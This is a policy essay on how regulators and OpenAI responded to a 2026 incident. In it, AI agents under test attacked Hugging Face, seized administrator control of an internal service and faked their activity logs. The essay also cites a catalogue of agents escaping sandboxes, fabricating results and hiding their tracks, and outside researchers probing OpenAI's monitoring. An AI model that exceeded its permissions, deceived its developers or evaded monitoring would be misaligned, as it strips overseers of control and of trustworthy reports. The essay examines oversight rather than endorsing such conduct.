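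Overall, the record fits a change in OpenAI's rules better than a new premise about speed. OpenAI revised the conditions under which a large run may start, which is a limit in *g*, but kept its plan to build and release stronger models as soon as it meets those conditions. The October decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra might be evidence of a larger change if the model had passed the written tests and staff still judged it unsafe, because OpenAI would then have given up a finished product when none of its rules required it to. If staff canceled the launch over a fault they could have fixed in a few weeks, the decision was another repair.

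## Whether regulators changed their premises

When the Hugging Face attack became public in July 2026, American and European rules for advanced AI rested largely on three premises: that developers can investigate their own failures, that companies need no permission to release a model, and that the state should step in only after someone has been harmed. The attack called all three into question. California's governor has since proposed replacing most of them, while the White House has defended them.

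### Settings, instruments and goals

Political scientists have their own version of the two loops. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), Peter Hall's study of British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, distinguishes three orders of change. A first-order change adjusts the settings of an existing policy instrument, as when ministers raise an interest rate. A second-order change introduces a different instrument for the same goal, as when the Treasury put cash limits on much of public spending in 1976. A third-order change alters the goals or their ranking, along with the beliefs behind them. Hall's example was the turn from Keynesian to monetarist policy at the end of the 1970s, when ministers put low inflation ahead of low unemployment.

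First-order change is single-loop learning. Hall's "settings", such as the interest rate, correspond to whether the furnace is on, not to the thermostat's 68 degrees. Third-order change is double-loop learning because *g* changes, and usually *m* does too.

Second-order change can be either single-loop or double-loop learning. Suppose a law requires developers to investigate serious incidents and report them within 15 days. Cutting the deadline to two days would be a first-order change. Handing the investigation to outside experts would be a second-order change, because the method changes but the goal of preventing accidents stays the same. Legislators would have little reason to do this unless they had stopped assuming that developers investigate themselves well, and revising that assumption is double-loop learning under the broader definition used here.

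Hall also found that officials and their expert advisers manage the first two kinds of change, mostly by looking back at how earlier policy worked. Third-order change also involves politicians, the press and outside groups, because by then the experts disagree and someone has to decide which of them to believe.

### What thalidomide changed

American drug law is a clear case of a regulator's premise changing after a disaster, but it also shows how easily people can overstate the disaster's role. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in dozens of other countries. More than 10,000 babies were born with missing or malformed limbs and other defects after their mothers took it. A 1938 US law required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, but an application took effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time. Frances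 Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept objecting that the evidence on thalidomide was inadequate, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. The manufacturer had still given it to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, a practice the law hardly regulated.

In October 1962, President Kennedy signed amendments that required drug makers to show by well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA much more control over trials and ended automatic approval, so a drug could not go on sale until the agency approved it. This rule contradicts the premise recorded in the 1938 law, that a drug may go on sale unless an official objects.

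Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about high prices, and his 1961 bill already required proof of effectiveness. By June 1962 a Senate committee had badly weakened the bill. The next month the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story, and Congress passed a much stronger version within three months. Thalidomide therefore revived a failing bill rather than producing the idea of an effectiveness requirement, and it probably explains why Congress tightened control of trials.

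The effectiveness rule would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked well as a sedative. A stubborn reviewer had already kept it off under the existing safety rule. Kefauver's proposals on patents and prices, which had nothing to do with birth defects, were left out of the law. A disaster can therefore give legislators the votes for a new premise even if it hasn't shown that the old one was wrong.

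### Reporting laws that missed the attack

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the main American law on the safety of the most advanced models. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

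California legislative staff wrote in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. A developer must describe its own practices but doesn't need approval to release a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any of the larger companies.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident, three of which require harm: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.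 This counts even if no harm follows, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and must not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

A deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The clause on deception came closest to applying, since the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer might have argued that the exemption did not apply because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. But the state would still have had to decide that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

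This was an awkward result for a law meant partly to help the government learn. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may act too late. The law relies on developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives the government some power to check, so that later policy can build on what it finds. But the law's definition of an incident, which is its rule for errors (*e*), mostly covers deaths, injuries and enormous losses, so it excluded the most instructive AI incident of the year.

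New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but the final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. A New York official would therefore have faced the same question about July and probably given the same answer.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must have it checked against the Act's requirements before sale, and in most cases the provider does the checking itself. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within ten days if someone dies, and within 15 days otherwise. The provider itself then investigates, in cooperation with the authorities. It must tell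 them before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes, which is a useful safeguard.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Article 73 also applies only to systems on the European market, and the main model in the July attack had never been put on any market.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Since the reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, this would in practice postpone it as well. The Commission's reasons were that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules. Moving a date is a first-order change, and no AI failure prompted this one, which was proposed eight months before the Hugging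 Face attack.

### The deadline and the definition

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, including a wider definition of incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations, published in November, would also cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours.

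According to OpenAI's own chronology, the company discovered on July 5 that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. If the law had counted this as a reportable loss of control, a 15-day deadline would have run out on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 48-hour deadline would have run out on July 7, the day OpenAI restarted its tests and four days before the attack began. Under the existing definition, neither deadline would have applied, so the shorter deadline is useful only with the wider definition. Both are useful only if somebody at the state office could understand the report and had the power to keep the tests suspended.

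OpenAI itself has asked for a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that SB 53 require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security. This drops the condition that harm must already have happened. But the proposal closely matches July's failure, so it would do less about, for example, a model that secretly altered its developer's own research results.

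### Sacramento and Washington

In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down. In his veto message he agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it mostly requires developers to report incidents only after deaths or injuries. In Argyris's terms, the veto message stated Newsom's espoused theory, but SB 53 is better evidence of his theory-in-use.

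The November recommendations go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces the governor's announcement that "the state, not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a model halted if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court.

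These proposals would replace the premise that developers can check themselves and, for the worst cases, the premise that harm must occur before regulators act. It is less clear whether they would change the premise about permission. A developer would have to meet the standards throughout its work, but the published accounts describe nothing like the FDA approval a drug needs before it can be sold. For AI systems that build their successors, the report recommends standby power to impose a cap, but a line quoted on AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom* reads, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

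President Trump, by contrast, said that the incidents reinforced his view that the industry could oversee itself, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. On September 29, 2026, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a safety accord that he called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord has no legal force, though it states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

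That view has some support, since OpenAI disclosed the attack, invited outside researchers and delayed its next model without any law requiring it to. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and Fortune (2026) objected more generally that the public knows about these hacks only because the companies chose to reveal them. If a company had kept quiet, no institution would have discovered the incident or required the company to disclose it. A president who judges self-policing by disclosed incidents therefore misses any incidents that companies kept quiet.

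The accord's outside auditor would add to internal checks, but the company would hire the auditor and its own board would receive the findings. The idea is also not entirely new. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* of July 2023, seven companies promised President Biden that independent experts would do some of the security testing before release.

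| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who investigates a failure | What a developer needs before release | What triggers a duty to report, or state action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer | A published framework and report | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; some deception |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; in force from January 2027 | The developer | Much the same as in California | The same definition as California's |
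| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Adopted; Commission proposed a delay | The provider, cooperating with authorities | A check that high-risk systems comply, usually by the provider | Harm that has happened |
| White House accord | Signed; no legal force | The developer and an auditor it engages | Internal controls | Nothing |
| California's recommendations | Need legislation | Licensed verifiers; the state after a shutdown order | Compliance with state standards | Loss of control, or evidence of an imminent catastrophe |

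California's recommendations do fairly well on the six tests, as far as anyone can apply them to a proposal. SB 53 and the veto put the old premise on record, and the proposed rules contradict it and cover hazards other than hacking. The failure also helped to prompt them, though the main ideas came from SB 1047, two years earlier. Much as with Kefauver's bill, an alarming event revived an existing proposal. California has not yet had to give anything up for the new premise or hold to it under pressure. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

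### Elections also change premises

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The Republican platform had promised this during the campaign. Three days later, a new order made American dominance in AI the central aim of policy. This was the largest recent change in American AI policy, and a third-order change in Hall's sense because it reordered the goals, but it was not a response to a failure in any AI system. Argyris and Schön would not have called it learning, since one side had won and replaced the other side's goals with its own.

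Elections and learning are sometimes hard to separate. Hall's own example, Britain's turn to monetarism, involved the 1979 election that Margaret Thatcher won, but it followed years of high inflation and high unemployment together, which the old approach could not explain. To tell learning from a mere change of power, an observer can look for a failure that the old premise did not predict and ask whether people who had held that premise changed their minds. In Britain, some had begun to before the election. The officials who had written Biden's order had not changed their minds when they lost their jobs in January 2025.

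By this standard, the small changes in Trump's policy during 2026 are more interesting than the reversal, because the same administration made them. In June it asked companies to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) notes that the order avoided mandatory licensing and that an earlier draft had set the period at 14 to 90 days. Changing the number of days is a first-order change. Asking to see the models at all was a larger step for officials who had previously played down safety concerns, but the Hugging Face attack cannot explain it because it happened a month later.

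Newsom changed his mind, but he may have had more than one reason. Jefferson Public Radio describes him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028 and connects his order to growing public alarm. He also had an opponent in Washington to set himself against. A politician can learn from a failure and benefit from it at the same time, and the record does not show how much each mattered. If he, or Becerra, kept to the new rules after the public lost interest and a large AI company threatened to leave the state, that would be good evidence of learning.

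### Investigators whom no company appoints

The most detailed alternatives address the premise that developers can investigate themselves. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

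METR could point to evidence from before the attack. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, collected for a risk report that drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The cases include escapes from sandboxes, fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to conceal something. The catalogue shows that the July attack belonged to a known pattern, but not how common such conduct is, because nobody knows the total number of agent sessions from which the cases came.

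METR's investigators would ask how the misconduct happened, what caused it, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned remedies would remove the cause. To find out, they would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. They might also retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behavior disappeared. This is far more access than OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research.

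Most of these questions, however, concern the model. The investigator might also learn from the staff interviews why managers decided as they did, but only with a mandate to ask about management.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, has that mandate. It can compel documents and testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, have proposed a federal body of this kind, as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency* reports. It would open an investigation only after defined triggers, stay within the incident, protect some confidential information, and take priority over other agencies' inquiries. The Aspen Institute has published a similar framework for the states, according to Fox-Sowell, in *Should states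 treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

The NTSB is well placed for double-loop learning because it writes no rules and, since 1975, has been independent of the department that does, so it can criticize the regulator's own assumptions. California's recommendations lack this separation. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each shutdown order, then judge and update its own safety guidance. This duty would also depend on a shutdown order, so it might not arise if a developer had already stopped the model itself, as OpenAI did in July.

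The NTSB also addresses its recommendations to named organizations and publishes whether they complied. Outsiders can see whether an airline accepted a recommendation, what it did instead if not, and whether investigators had to repeat the advice after the next accident, as they did with NASA. Over several years, these records provide some of the evidence that the six tests require.

### Secrecy, expertise and speed

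Developers can reasonably object that an investigator would hold dangerous secrets. A full record of the July attack would include unknown flaws in widely used software and details of unreleased models. Attackers also target outside bodies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, after a researcher's app left a system exposed. Other attackers later probed its infrastructure. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive material, though some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle.

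Congress has protected secrets in aviation without hiding the findings. The NTSB publishes its reports, but the law bars plaintiffs from using its conclusions in a damages suit. A similar rule might lead AI developers' staff to speak more freely, since lawsuits are one reason for the gaps in companies' own post-mortems. SB 53 protects secrets more crudely. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, and according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the state will publish only an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary. In a year with only one or two incidents, officials may have to omit almost everything another developer could learn from. The White House went further in August and kept its whole framework for vetting models private (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

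Expertise is harder to arrange. Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the knowledge to investigate an incident like this one. Most people with the knowledge work for the developers or need their cooperation. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. People also move between policy research, AI companies and government. By the time the Carnegie report on SB 53 appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had gone to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

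But outsiders can be good at this work. In October 2026 one METR employee and one from Redwood Research published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A bigger obstacle than a shortage of competent people is that the company decides whether to let them in. California's panel suggested that state officials might assign evaluators, so that a developer could not choose one or decline to rehire it. Two laws that Newsom signed in September make this easier by setting standards for auditors and creating a public register of them.

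The strongest objection to full investigations is that they are slow. METR accepts that one could take weeks or months, and NTSB investigations often take more than a year. At the NTSB's pace, a final report on the July attack would appear in the second half of 2027, when nobody would be using the models involved. METR suggests starting with narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts, and the NTSB likewise publishes a preliminary report, usually within about a month.

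A late report would still be worth having. By 2027 the flaw in OpenAI's package service will be of historical interest only, but the company will presumably still have people on call at night who must decide whether an odd alert is a reason to stop an expensive run. If investigators had asked the staff how they decided on June 27, their findings would be useful to those people.
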